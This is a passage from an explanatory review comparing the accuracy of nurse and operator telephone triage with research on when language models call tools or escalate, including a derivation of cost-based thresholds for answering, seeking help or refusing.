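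Staff asked on average 21% of the questions that a panel of doctors considered essential. Their advice was right in 58% of calls, too cautious in 1% and not cautious enough in 41%. The 58% overstates how well they triaged, because staying at home was right for four of the seven cases, and a centre that gave every caller that advice would have scored 57%. Staff told only 17 of the 153 callers who needed to be seen that evening to come in, and Derkx and colleagues could find no clinical reason for seven of those 17 decisions.

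Asking the right questions didn't guarantee the right advice. Doctors phoned back six callers with fever who had mentioned an antimalarial drug, and told four of them to look after themselves at home. The centre that asked the largest share of essential questions (42%) gave the right advice in only 52% of its calls. None of the cases needed immediate care, so these results apply to moderately urgent problems.

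A developer could use similar pairs to test AI routing. The two requests in each pair would differ only in a fact the user leaves out unless asked, such as other medicines they take, and the developer would check whether the system's route changes for the right reason. A system that always answers directly would get one request in each pair right, as the Dutch centres mostly did.

Giesen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2007) found better results in *Safety of telephone triage in general practitioner cooperatives*. Five simulated patients called nurses at four Dutch cooperatives, where family doctors share out-of-hours work. Experts had assigned one of four urgency levels to each role the patients played. The nurses rated urgency correctly in 69% of 352 calls, too low in 19% and too high in the remaining 12%. Nurses with specific training in using the guidelines did better, but whether they had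 previously worked in primary care or in hospitals made no significant difference to how often they underestimated urgency.

The nurses correctly identified 76% of urgent calls (sensitivity) and 95% of non-urgent calls (specificity), and 83% of their urgent ratings were right. These figures imply that about a quarter of the calls were urgent. If only 5% had been urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made just 44% of the urgent ratings right. Similarly, a test set for AI routing that is full of hard cases would overstate the value of an escalation.

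In *Performance of a new guideline for telephone triage in out-of-hours services*, Morreel, Philips and colleagues (2020) tested a Belgian guideline before it was introduced. The guideline had six urgency levels and was for 1733, a new national number for out-of-hours care. Twelve ambulance dispatch operators used it to handle ten vignettes, which family doctors acted out over the telephone. The operators chose the right level in 35% of calls.

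| Study | Who took the calls | Calls | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giesen and colleagues | Nurses at 4 Dutch cooperatives | 352 | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Derkx and colleagues | Triage staff at 17 Dutch centres | 357 | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Morreel and colleagues | 12 Belgian operators | 120 | 35% | 26% | 39% |

The Belgian operators' 42% sensitivity for life-threatening problems is based on only two vignettes, a man with severe abdominal pain and a baby with heat stroke. They recognised the urgency in 10 of 24 answers. Their most understandable errors were overcautious. Only one in eleven or twelve chose the right urgency level for a man with chest pain from hyperventilation, who needed no care at that moment. The operators were also overconfident, rating their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 on average although most of the urgency levels they chose were wrong.

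The operators knew it was a test, had only half a day's training and were using ambiguous instructions, so the pilot is better evidence about the guideline than about the operators. Morreel and colleagues judged the guideline not ready for use, but the Belgian government went ahead with an improved version that nobody had validated.

### Nurses compared with doctors

In the Central Denmark Region, family doctors answer out-of-hours calls themselves and use no decision software. In Denmark's Capital Region, nurses answer most of these calls and must use software that guides their questions. *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage* (Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) compared calls recorded by both services in late 2016. The sample included 806 random calls and 405 "high-risk" calls, defined as calls about abdominal pain in patients aged 30 or over.

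Medical students beeped out anything that identified the service or the profession of the person answering. Twenty-four experienced doctors then rated the calls, one doctor per call, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant the right urgency. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as undertriage and 6 or 7 as overtriage, so small errors, rated 3 or 5, counted as neither.

In the high-risk calls, nurses had about half the family doctors' risk of undertriage (a relative risk of 0.47) and about four times their risk of overtriage (3.93). *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (2020), an earlier paper from the project, found the same pattern in random calls. Nurses undertriaged 3.7% of these calls, compared with 7.3% for family doctors and 6.1% for doctors from various other specialties.

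The nurses worked in a different region, under different rules, and with software built to avoid undertriage. Graversen and colleagues could not separate these influences, so the nurses themselves may not have been more careful. They also cite interviews in which nurses saw themselves as providing a service rather than guarding access to care, which might make them more willing to offer an appointment. Similarly, a developer who changed both a model and its routing instructions could not tell which change had helped.

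Undertriage of high-risk calls was twice as common at night, at 13.2% compared with 6.4% during the day and evening (relative risk 2.1). Staff tiredness or pressure to ration the few appointments available at night could be the reason. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.05 to 4.07, because only 32 high-risk calls were undertriaged in total. Among randomly selected calls, the time of day had no significant effect. The doctors rating the calls could also see when each one took place, which may have influenced their ratings.

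Only one assessor rated each call, though earlier tests had found acceptable agreement between assessors on what counted as undertriage or overtriage. Recordings can also lack symptoms that nobody asked about, a problem that simulated patients avoid. If nobody asks a caller about bruises, for example, the assessor can't tell whether there are any and may approve advice that the answer would have changed.

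Other comparisons of nurses' and doctors' accuracy have had inconsistent results, according to Lake and colleagues. They cite a randomised trial that found no difference in deaths within seven days between callers who spoke to a nurse and those who spoke to a doctor.

### What makes mistakes more likely

Some errors start with the choice of guideline. In the stroke calls, nurses had chosen "neurological deficit" as the main complaint in 76% of the calls the software rated highly urgent and 44% of those it rated less urgent. They had chosen dizziness in 3% of the highly urgent calls and 17% of the others. The questions that follow depend on that first choice, and a stroke can cause dizziness, although many dizzy callers did have harmless inner-ear problems. Morreel and colleagues noticed the same fault in the Belgian guideline, where one set of symptoms could lead to different urgency levels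 under different headings.

Operators can also overuse a vague category. In *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*, Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues (2021) report that operators in a trial run put 30% of calls under "unclear problem", when only 11.9% were unclear. A revision replaced this category with "unwell for no clear reason", which operators used for 6.5% of calls in 2018.

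Unusual symptoms make the first choice harder. Erkelens and colleagues note that the signs of a mini-stroke can be vague and have often gone by the time the patient calls. Second-hand accounts may be a problem too. In their study, someone other than the patient made 81% of the calls that the software rated highly urgent and 69% of the rest. This difference doesn't show that such accounts mislead nurses or make them overcautious, because people having a serious stroke may be unable to telephone.

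Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2024), in *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres*, reviewed 62 studies and found 13 factors that affect the conversation, including calls made on someone else's behalf. Workload had some of the clearest effects. When queues grew, staff spoke faster and more mechanically, and could make quick decisions on little information. Long shifts and night shifts also made communication worse, as did using several computer systems at once, especially for beginners. Decision software helped by structuring the call and reminding staff of important questions. But 40 of the 62 studies were qualitative, mostly based on interviews, and the review is about communication, so it doesn't show how many wrong decisions a long queue causes.

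Poots, Morgan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 96 studies in *A systematic review and ‘best-fit’ framework synthesis of contributory factors*. The factors they list include the caller's age, malfunctioning technology, noise in the room and asking for a second opinion when in doubt. Only five of the studies used data on actual adverse events, and 29 did not define safety.

Nurses also differ in how readily they call a case urgent. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* (2025) describes an experiment that estimated the point at which each nurse would move a case from the lower urgency codes to the higher ones. The estimates closely matched the nurses' real decisions over a year, so two callers with the same problem may get different advice depending on which nurse answers.

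### Call handlers without clinical training

In England and Scotland, people without clinical training answer many of these calls, using software that supplies the questions. There is little evidence on how safe this is. *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services* (Sexton, Dale and colleagues, 2022) found 31 studies of telephone triage with such software. Nurses did the triage in 26 of them, and only a few included call handlers without clinical training. Poots and colleagues found that only two of 96 studies focused on non-clinical staff.

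One of those two was the Belgian pilot. Its operators chose from six levels instead of the Dutch nurses' four, used a guideline they had barely seen and triaged a different set of cases, so the gap between their 35% accuracy and the nurses' 69% doesn't show that clinical training doubles accuracy. Sexton and colleagues conclude that the safety of triage by non-clinicians still needs evaluation.

### Telling callers when to call back

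Doctors call this advice safety-netting. It gives undertriaged patients a second chance, provided they know what to watch for. In the Dutch test, staff gave on average only 40% of the advice on home care and calling back that the panel of doctors expected.

Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, studied recordings of 96 calls between English family doctors and their patients, which were ordinary consultations rather than triage calls. The doctors gave safety-netting advice in 60% of the calls. About two-thirds of the advice included something specific, such as a new symptom or a time limit, and the rest was general, such as to come back if things got worse. Only four consultations included anything in writing.

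A language model that answers directly could do the same by stating which new symptom or missing fact would change its answer, and the user would have it in writing. Patients don't always remember spoken advice correctly. Of 55 patients who had received safety-netting advice and answered a question about it, 38 remembered it, while 13 of 35 who had received none said they had received some.

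## How well do language models judge when they need a tool?

A language model that has a search engine or a calculator usually decides when to use it. In tests from 2026, most models decided badly. Several searched for almost every question, and one searched for none. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, searched about as often as it should have, but its searches helped no more than if it had picked the questions at random. A small classifier can often predict from a model's internal activations when the model will fail without a tool, but acting on those predictions has improved answers less than the predictions' accuracy would suggest.

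Researchers first studied a narrower problem, which was when a model should look up documents. In adaptive retrieval, which dates from about 2023, a system does this only when the model seems uncertain. Adaptive-RAG, a 2024 method, instead uses a separate small model trained to sort questions by whether they need no lookup, one lookup or several. Wu and colleagues point out that this work mostly used uncertainty as a stand-in for whether a lookup was worthwhile, and that it covered only one kind of tool.

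### Running every question both ways

Wu and colleagues ran each question without the tool, with the tool forced, and with the choice left to the model, a comparison that triage researchers can't make with real patients. Averaging the higher of the first two scores for each question gives the best score that any policy for using the tool could have reached with hindsight.

Their main test used 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations, 238 of which had no Wikipedia page. Each model wrote a paragraph about each one. GPT-4o then split the paragraph into separate claims and checked them against the web. The score was the share of claims that were correct. A paragraph with no checkable claims scored 0, so an honest "I don't know" scored the same as a paragraph in which every claim was false.

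| Model | No search | Search forced | Own choice (share searched) | Same share at random | Best in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
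| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |

The column for random searches is calculated from the paper's other figures. A model that ran searches on a random 30% of questions would, on average, get 30% of the gain from searching on all of them.

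Forcing GPT-5.5 to search barely changed its average score, because gains on some questions nearly cancelled out losses on others. The best policy in hindsight searched on 39% of the questions and scored 0.94. When search was optional, GPT-5.5 searched on 32%, close to the ideal share, but scored the same as if it had never searched. The number of tool calls is therefore a poor measure of a model's judgement, just as the number of urgent codes is a poor measure of whether the right callers got them.

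GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, chose much better. It searched on only 30% of the questions but got about three-quarters of the gain from searching on all of them. It still searched too seldom, since the best policy would have searched on 61%.

Llama, Gemma and the Qwen3 Instruct model searched almost every time, so their scores matched those for forced search. Mistral never searched, which lowered its score by 0.13. Both habits are bad, but always searching worked better on this test, where forced search beat no search by at least 0.11 for all six open models. Mistral's behavior varied by question set, though. It searched for 44% of questions in a second set, drawn from real user requests, and for 80% in a third set of short factual questions.

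GPT-5.5 also did better on the short factual questions. Forced search lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%, but it scored 66% when it could choose whether to search, so it avoided most of the harmful searches. It went back to overusing tools when it had a calculator. It used the calculator for 66% of the problems in one multiplication set, although it got 99% of them right unaided.

The 0.94 is probably higher than better routing could achieve. Suppose a model's answers score 0.8 half the time and 0.9 the other half, whether or not it searches. Its average is 0.85, but the better of two attempts, one with search and one without, averages 0.875 even though searching made no difference. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, and GPT-4o's verdicts may vary too. Running each condition several times would show how much of the gap between 0.85 and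 0.94 is due to chance.

GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer leading models may choose better. Many of the later papers still test small open models, partly because researchers can't read the activations of a model they can use only through a company's servers.

### How a tool can spoil an answer

Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's scores into three bands: up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9. The model needed help with the 350 questions on which its unaided answer fell in the lower two bands. Search moved 154 of those answers (44%) into a higher band. It also moved 48 of the 150 answers already in the top band (32%) into a lower one.

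The other answers mostly stayed in the same band, and Wu and colleagues conclude that many searches are redundant. The bands are too coarse to support that conclusion, because an answer can improve from 0.2 to 0.8 and stay in the middle band. The best policy, which searched only where search raised the score, did so for 61% of the questions. Search therefore improved about 305 of the 500 answers, nearly twice as many as the bands show.

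One of the spoiled answers was about "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and got every claim right. With search, it found pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. It then wrote about football and scored 0.58. The search engine had worked as intended, but its results led the model from a sensible reading of the question to a less likely one.

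Even an exact tool can also make a model less accurate. Forcing models to use a calculator on word problems with large numbers cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 18% to 2% and Mistral's from 52% to 28%. The calculator made no arithmetic mistakes, but the models still had to work out which calculation the problem required, write it in a valid form and use the result properly. When given the choice, Llama used the calculator on 97% of these problems.

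The models' answers about whether they needed help did not reliably predict what they did. Wu and colleagues worded the question in several ways, such as "Do you know the answer to the question?", and small changes could alter the reply. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering that it needed no help. Most models also made too many calls when the prompt told them how many they had left.

### Overuse on easy problems

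In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on maths problems. The tool was a program that runs Python code. Each model first tried every problem eight times without the tool. If it was right at least half the time, the problem counted as simple for that model, and otherwise as complex. The model then tried the problems again with the option of using the tool.

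Having the tool made the models worse at simple, grade-school problems, which they could already do without it. Average accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points for six models from commercial developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, by 3.3 points for four models specially trained in tool use, and by 14.5 points for six general open models. On complex problems, the tool raised the commercial models' accuracy from 16% to 46%. Yet the models hardly adjusted their tool use to the type of problem. Each group averaged only 0.05 to 0.15 more calls on a complex problem than on a simple one.

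These figures somewhat overstate the typical loss. Two small Llama models, which lost 28 and 49 points, account for most of the 14.5-point average, while the four Qwen models in the same group lost about 2.5 points on average. The method also exaggerates the loss, because Zeng and colleagues used the same eight attempts to sort the problems and to score them. A problem that a model solved by luck is classed as simple, and the model is then likely to do worse on any second try. Averaging over all the problems removes this effect, and GPT-5.2 still fell from about 95% to 92% by that measure, so the loss is real but smaller than the 4.3 points reported for its simple problems.

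It is also unclear whether the calls themselves did the harm. GLM-4.6 made only 0.09 calls per simple problem and lost 5 points. For the calls alone to explain that loss, they would have to have caused wrong answers on more than half of the problems where the model made one. Some of the loss may come from the instructions about the tool, which the model reads even when it makes no call. Oddly, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 959 of the 1,319 grade-school problems in its complex group, while the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B had 227. This suggests that the scoring rejected many of Claude's answers for some reason other than bad maths.

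To measure more finely what the models could do unaided, Zeng and colleagues ran each problem 1,024 times without the tool. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls per problem on those it solved unaided more than 90% of the time. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems they almost never solved unaided. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge the limits of their knowledge, and call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion". In triage terms, these models both overtriage and undertriage. Making them more or less cautious would reduce one error but increase the other.

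Models also call tools that can't help. When every available tool was irrelevant to the request, leading models made no tool calls 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%.

### How training encourages needless calls

Developers often teach tool use by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, tool calls carry no penalty, so training favours any call that raises the chance of success even slightly. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, and its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on a set of hard competition questions.

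The trained model was far more accurate than the original, so its extra calls weren't necessarily wasteful. To find out how many of the calls it needed, Zeng and colleagues trained it further with a small penalty for each one. A correct answer still earned 1 and a wrong answer lost 1, but each call reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05. A correct answer after ten calls still earned 0.5, so the model could never gain by giving a wrong answer to save calls.

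The average number of calls per problem fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for this model, and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a larger one with 32 billion parameters. Accuracy across three sets of problems dropped by about one point for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger one. These results are the paper's best evidence that most of the calls were unnecessary. Some of the calls may still have helped on the hardest problems, since the smaller model's accuracy on one set of 30 competition questions fell from 40.0% to 35.8%.

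The other remedy trained the model on pairs of answers to the same problem, teaching it to prefer an answer that used at most two tool calls over one that used many. After this training, ReTool-32B, which had already been trained to use tools, made 82.8% fewer calls and became about 3 points more accurate. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls and gained about 1 point overall, but its accuracy on the same 30 competition questions fell from 43.3% to 33.3%. Both remedies worked well on average but need testing on more hard problems.

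Later work makes the comparison between running with and without a tool part of training. *CoBRA* (2026), from researchers at Tencent's WeChat and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes a method that runs the same small model both ways and measures the difference in reward. Training starts with questions where one way clearly earns more reward. For models that work with images, *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) describes a reward for tool calls that supply necessary evidence. With this reward, calls that gathered evidence the model already had fell from 13.5% to 1.0% of all calls. Choosing the wrong tool remained the most common error, so a model can learn to make fewer calls without learning which tool to use.

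### Why asking for fewer calls cuts the useful ones too

A developer could tell a model to call tools less often instead of retraining it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using When2Tool, a collection of tasks that covers three reasons for needing a tool.

| Why the model may need a tool | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Computation: the numbers may be too large | Add 20 and 20 | Multiply numbers in the billions or trillions |
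| Knowledge: the fact may be missing from its training | Name the capital of France | Answer a question about an invented place |
| Reliable execution: there may be too many steps to follow without a slip | Predict the output of a one-line program | Trace a program through 20 rounds of a loop |

Because the places are invented, no model can have learned the answer. Across six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, average accuracy without tools was 69% on easy tasks and 16% on hard ones. When the models had tools but no advice about using them, they made calls freely. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

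Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly. The models made about 0.46 fewer calls per task on average, and their accuracy fell by 8.4 points. Accuracy fell most on hard tasks, by 11.1 points, although calls fell less there than on easy tasks. The instruction makes a model less willing to call any tool, but gives it no new way to tell which tasks it can manage alone. A telephone nurse told to assign fewer urgent codes would have the same difficulty.

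The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B's accuracy dropped from 93.7% to 77.3% as its tool calls fell by more than half, whereas the two Llama models became slightly more accurate. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed very little. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool eliminated many calls on easy tasks but still lowered accuracy on hard ones. It also sharply reduced the Llama models' accuracy, because they wrote about calling a tool and then failed to issue a valid call. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

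### Predicting need from a model's activations

Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it turns the request into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. Sun and colleagues ran each model on 900 training tasks without tools and recorded which ones it got wrong. They then trained a probe for each model to predict those failures from its activations, and tested the probes on 2,250 new tasks.

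Across the six models, the probes reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that the model fails without a tool than to a randomly chosen task that it solves without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Studies of the Emergency Severity Index use the same measure under the name C statistic.

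Sun and colleagues used each prediction to write the opening of the model's reply. If the probe predicted success, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it began "I need to use a tool for this question". The model continued from that opening and could still do the opposite. On average, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The instruction to use tools sparingly had cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy five times as much. Accuracy on hard tasks fell by only 0.8 points, because the probe removed few of the tool calls on those tasks.

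The average combines very different results, from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B to a gain of 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B, so a developer would have to test the method on their own model before relying on it.

Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers on six open models. They allowed searches for only 40% of the 500 names and terms, and gave them to the questions with the highest predicted need. This raised scores by up to 0.05 compared with letting each model choose when to use the same number of searches. But the comparison favours the classifier, which ranked all 500 questions before any search took place. The model had to take the questions in order, as would a system that answers requests as they arrive, and could not search again once it had used up its searches.

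### Do models already know when they need a tool?

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on it, while Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misjudge what they know. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Zeng and colleagues observed what models did, whereas Sun and colleagues measured what a classifier could predict from the models' activations. Both sets of results are consistent with activations containing useful information that has too little influence on a model's choices.

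A probe doesn't show that the model knows when it needs a tool. The probe learns from hundreds of examples already marked right or wrong, and the model has no such list when it decides. Similarly, a researcher with enough recordings of triage calls might learn to predict which callers a nurse will misjudge, perhaps from the complaint the nurse picks first, but that wouldn't mean the nurse knew. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) also notes that the When2Tool probe predicts whether a tool is necessary, not whether the model will actually make a needless call.

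The probe may also be recognising tasks that look hard. In When2Tool, the difficult sums contain enormous numbers and the difficult questions mention unfamiliar things. To check, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, without any record of the model's errors. With the strictest comparable limit on calls, Qwen3-4B scored 82.2% using this probe and 84.8% using the original, so the record of the model's errors helped slightly. Sun and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out surface cues. The original probes still reached 0.83 to 0.96 among tasks of the same difficulty level, which is some evidence against that explanation. But each level mixes 15 types of task, and a probe could score well just by recognising the type.

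Probes did worse on questions that nobody had designed to be easy or hard.

| Test questions | Models | AUROC for predicting need |
|---|---|---|
| When2Tool tasks (Sun and colleagues) | 6 | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Six public question sets, using a probe trained on When2Tool (Sun and colleagues) | 1 | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Short factual questions (Wu and colleagues) | 6 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Names and terms from real chats (Wu and colleagues) | 6 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
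| Real user questions (Wu and colleagues) | 6 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

The gap is probably due more to the questions than to which layers were used. Wu and colleagues read activations from only the model's last layer, whereas Sun and colleagues combined all the layers, but Sun and colleagues still got 0.86 to 0.93 when they used the last layer alone. The bottom row matters most to a developer, and some of the probes there were little better than chance.

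Even a modest probe can be worth using if it works better than asking the model whether it needs a tool. Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, adjusting each so that the model made about 0.76 tool calls per task. Accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's own "yes" or "no", so the model's answer was informative, but the probe did better.

### A near-perfect probe that barely helped

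*அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small open model trained mainly on Tamil. During a four-day public preview in October 2026, an early version called a tool in response to 176 of 209 opening messages that didn't need one. In one case, it searched Wikipedia for "hi".

Kumaresan and colleagues compared the model's average activations for prompts that needed a tool with those for prompts that didn't. The difference between the two averages separated new prompts of each kind almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). When they subtracted that difference from the activations while the model was writing, needless calls fell from 176 to 126, and the model still made all 19 of the calls it needed. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. This shows that the difference influences the model's behaviour as well as predicting it, which an ordinary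 probe can't show.

But 126 of the 209 messages still triggered an unnecessary tool call. The preview also had hand-written rules about when to allow tools, and with those in place the change raised the number of usable replies only from 91 to 93 out of 159. Kumaresan and colleagues decided not to use the change. The rules may already have stopped many of the worst calls. The bigger problem was probably the model's lack of knowledge, which preventing needless searches doesn't fix. In a separate test of the version they later released, factual errors accounted for 61 of the 74 "unusable" verdicts. These are single runs on one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

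### Needing help is different from being helped

Even a perfect prediction of need wouldn't settle whether a model should use a tool, because it also matters how well the model uses it. When Wu and colleagues' classifier sent the word problems with the greatest predicted need to the calculator, Mistral's accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. The classifier was sending more problems to a tool that Mistral used badly.

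They also trained classifiers to predict whether a tool would improve the answer. These were less reliable because need depends only on the model and the question, while benefit also depends on what the tool returns and what the model does with it, neither of which exists when the model has to choose. Adding a description of the tool didn't consistently help.

*T-Lens* (2026) addresses cases where a model may be confident that it needs a tool, but none of the available tools fits the request. A safeguard that checks only for uncertainty would let the call through. Before a call runs, the method reads signals in the model's activations that indicate whether a tool is needed and whether the available tools fit. For each call it blocks, it reports which signals stood out, which helps in choosing what to do next. If the model is unsure how to make the call, asking the user may settle it, but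 if no tool fits, the system needs a different approach.

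## How sure should a system be before it answers without help?

A system that can estimate its chance of being right still needs a threshold above which it answers without help. That threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much help costs and how often help leads to a correct answer. With the same tool at the same price, it can be 85% for one request and 40% for another.

### Deriving the threshold

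Let $p$ be the chance that a direct answer is right, and $q$ the chance that an answer with help is right. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong answer and $c$ the amount spent on help, both in the same unit, such as money or minutes.

A direct answer is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)L$. A system that gets help pays $c$ whatever happens, and its answer is still wrong with probability $1-q$, so the expected cost is $c+(1-q)L$. Help is the cheaper route when

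$$c+(1-q)L<(1-p)L$$

Subtracting $L$ from both sides and dividing by $L$ gives the rule for when to escalate:

$$p<q-\frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose getting help carries a penalty of 5 and leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, and the model has an 80% chance of being right on its own.

| | Serious mistake ($L=100$) | Minor mistake ($L=10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
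| Expected cost of a direct answer | 20 | 2 |
| Expected cost with help | 5 + 10 = 15 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Cheaper route | Get help | Answer directly |

If help always leads to the right answer, $q$ is 1 and the threshold becomes $1-c/L$. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) use this version for a model that can either act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. If a mistake is four times as bad as handing over, the threshold is 75%. They prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, as long as the model's estimates of $p$ are accurate.

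Real help is often imperfect. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the version with $q$ for a small model that can pass its work to a larger one. Shaikh adds a term for the work still to do, so the threshold changes during a task. The derivation assumes that $q$ is the same for every case, which keeps the mathematics simple, but a system that relies on an average $q$ will get some cases wrong.

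Suppose the model has a 60% chance of correctly answering the user who had swallowed 500 mg of paracetamol and wanted to take another 500 mg, and that lookups in general lead to a right answer 90% of the time. At that general rate, with $L=100$ and $c=5$, the threshold is 85%, which favors looking up the label. But the label can't show when the user took the first dose. If reading it raises the chance of a right answer only to 62%, the threshold for this case is 57%, and answering directly is slightly better than looking it up. Asking the user would probably be better than either.

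The rule is easier to apply to such cases in the form $q-p>c/L$. Here help must raise the chance of being right by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile, however low the model's confidence is. When answers are either right or wrong, the left side is the expected value of what Wu and colleagues call utility. They found utility much harder to predict than need, so in practice $q$ may be the least reliable number in the calculation.

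### Adding refusal

Refusing also carries a loss, $r$, because the user leaves without an answer. If no help is available, refusing has a lower expected loss than answering when $p<1-r/L$. This is an old result in pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an item, which is to decline when the probability of the item's most likely label falls below a threshold that depends on the relative losses from an error and a rejection.

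When the system can also get help, the result depends on how $q$ varies with $p$. If $q$ is the same for every case, getting help and refusing each have a fixed expected loss, and the system should never choose the one with the larger loss. Answering alone, getting help and refusing are all useful only if help works better on some cases than on others. Suppose help halves the chance of error, and the losses are 100 for a mistake, 5 for getting help and 30 for refusing.

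| Chance of being right unaided | Cost of answering directly | Cost of getting help | Cost of refusing | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 7.5 | 30 | Answer directly |
| 75% | 25 | 17.5 | 30 | Get help |
| 40% | 60 | 35 | 30 | Refuse |

The system should answer directly when it is more than 90% sure, get help when it is between 50% and 90% sure, and refuse below 50%. If the penalty for refusing were only 10, the system would never get help.

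Medicine has a similar scheme. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer divide the probability that a patient has a disease into three ranges. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without further tests above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test between the two, basing the decision on the result. The MSD Manuals still teach both thresholds to clinicians in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*.

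A simpler version of their model has no test and only one threshold. If treating a sick patient brings a benefit $B$ and treating a healthy one does harm $H$, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$. The same formula applies to AI routing when the help is always right. Escalating a case that the model would get wrong saves $L-c$, and escalating one it would get right wastes $c$. With $B=L-c$ and $H=c$, the system should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds $c/L$.

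### The thresholds language models use by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models use when nobody tells them the consequences of acting or asking for help. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt included a statistic about how reliable such a prediction was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or hand the decision to a person.

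Every model handed over less often as the stated accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju summarised each model in one number by fitting a straight line to its results and finding its threshold, the accuracy at which the model would hand over half the time. The last column below, calculated from that threshold, shows how many times as bad as a handover a mistake would have to be for the threshold to be right, if the person is always correct.

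| Model | Implied threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in handovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None fits |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would hand over more than half of its decisions even if its predictions were certain to be right.

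Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Four pairs of models are a small sample, and the Llama and Mistral pairs mix different designs, so their sizes are hard to compare. But the Qwen and GPT-5 pairs showed opposite results, so a developer can't assume that a larger model will escalate more, or less, than a smaller one.

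None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't specify how much weight to give mistakes. But a developer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and changed nothing else would be giving mistakes about a fifth as much weight as before, probably without noticing.

### What overconfidence does to a threshold

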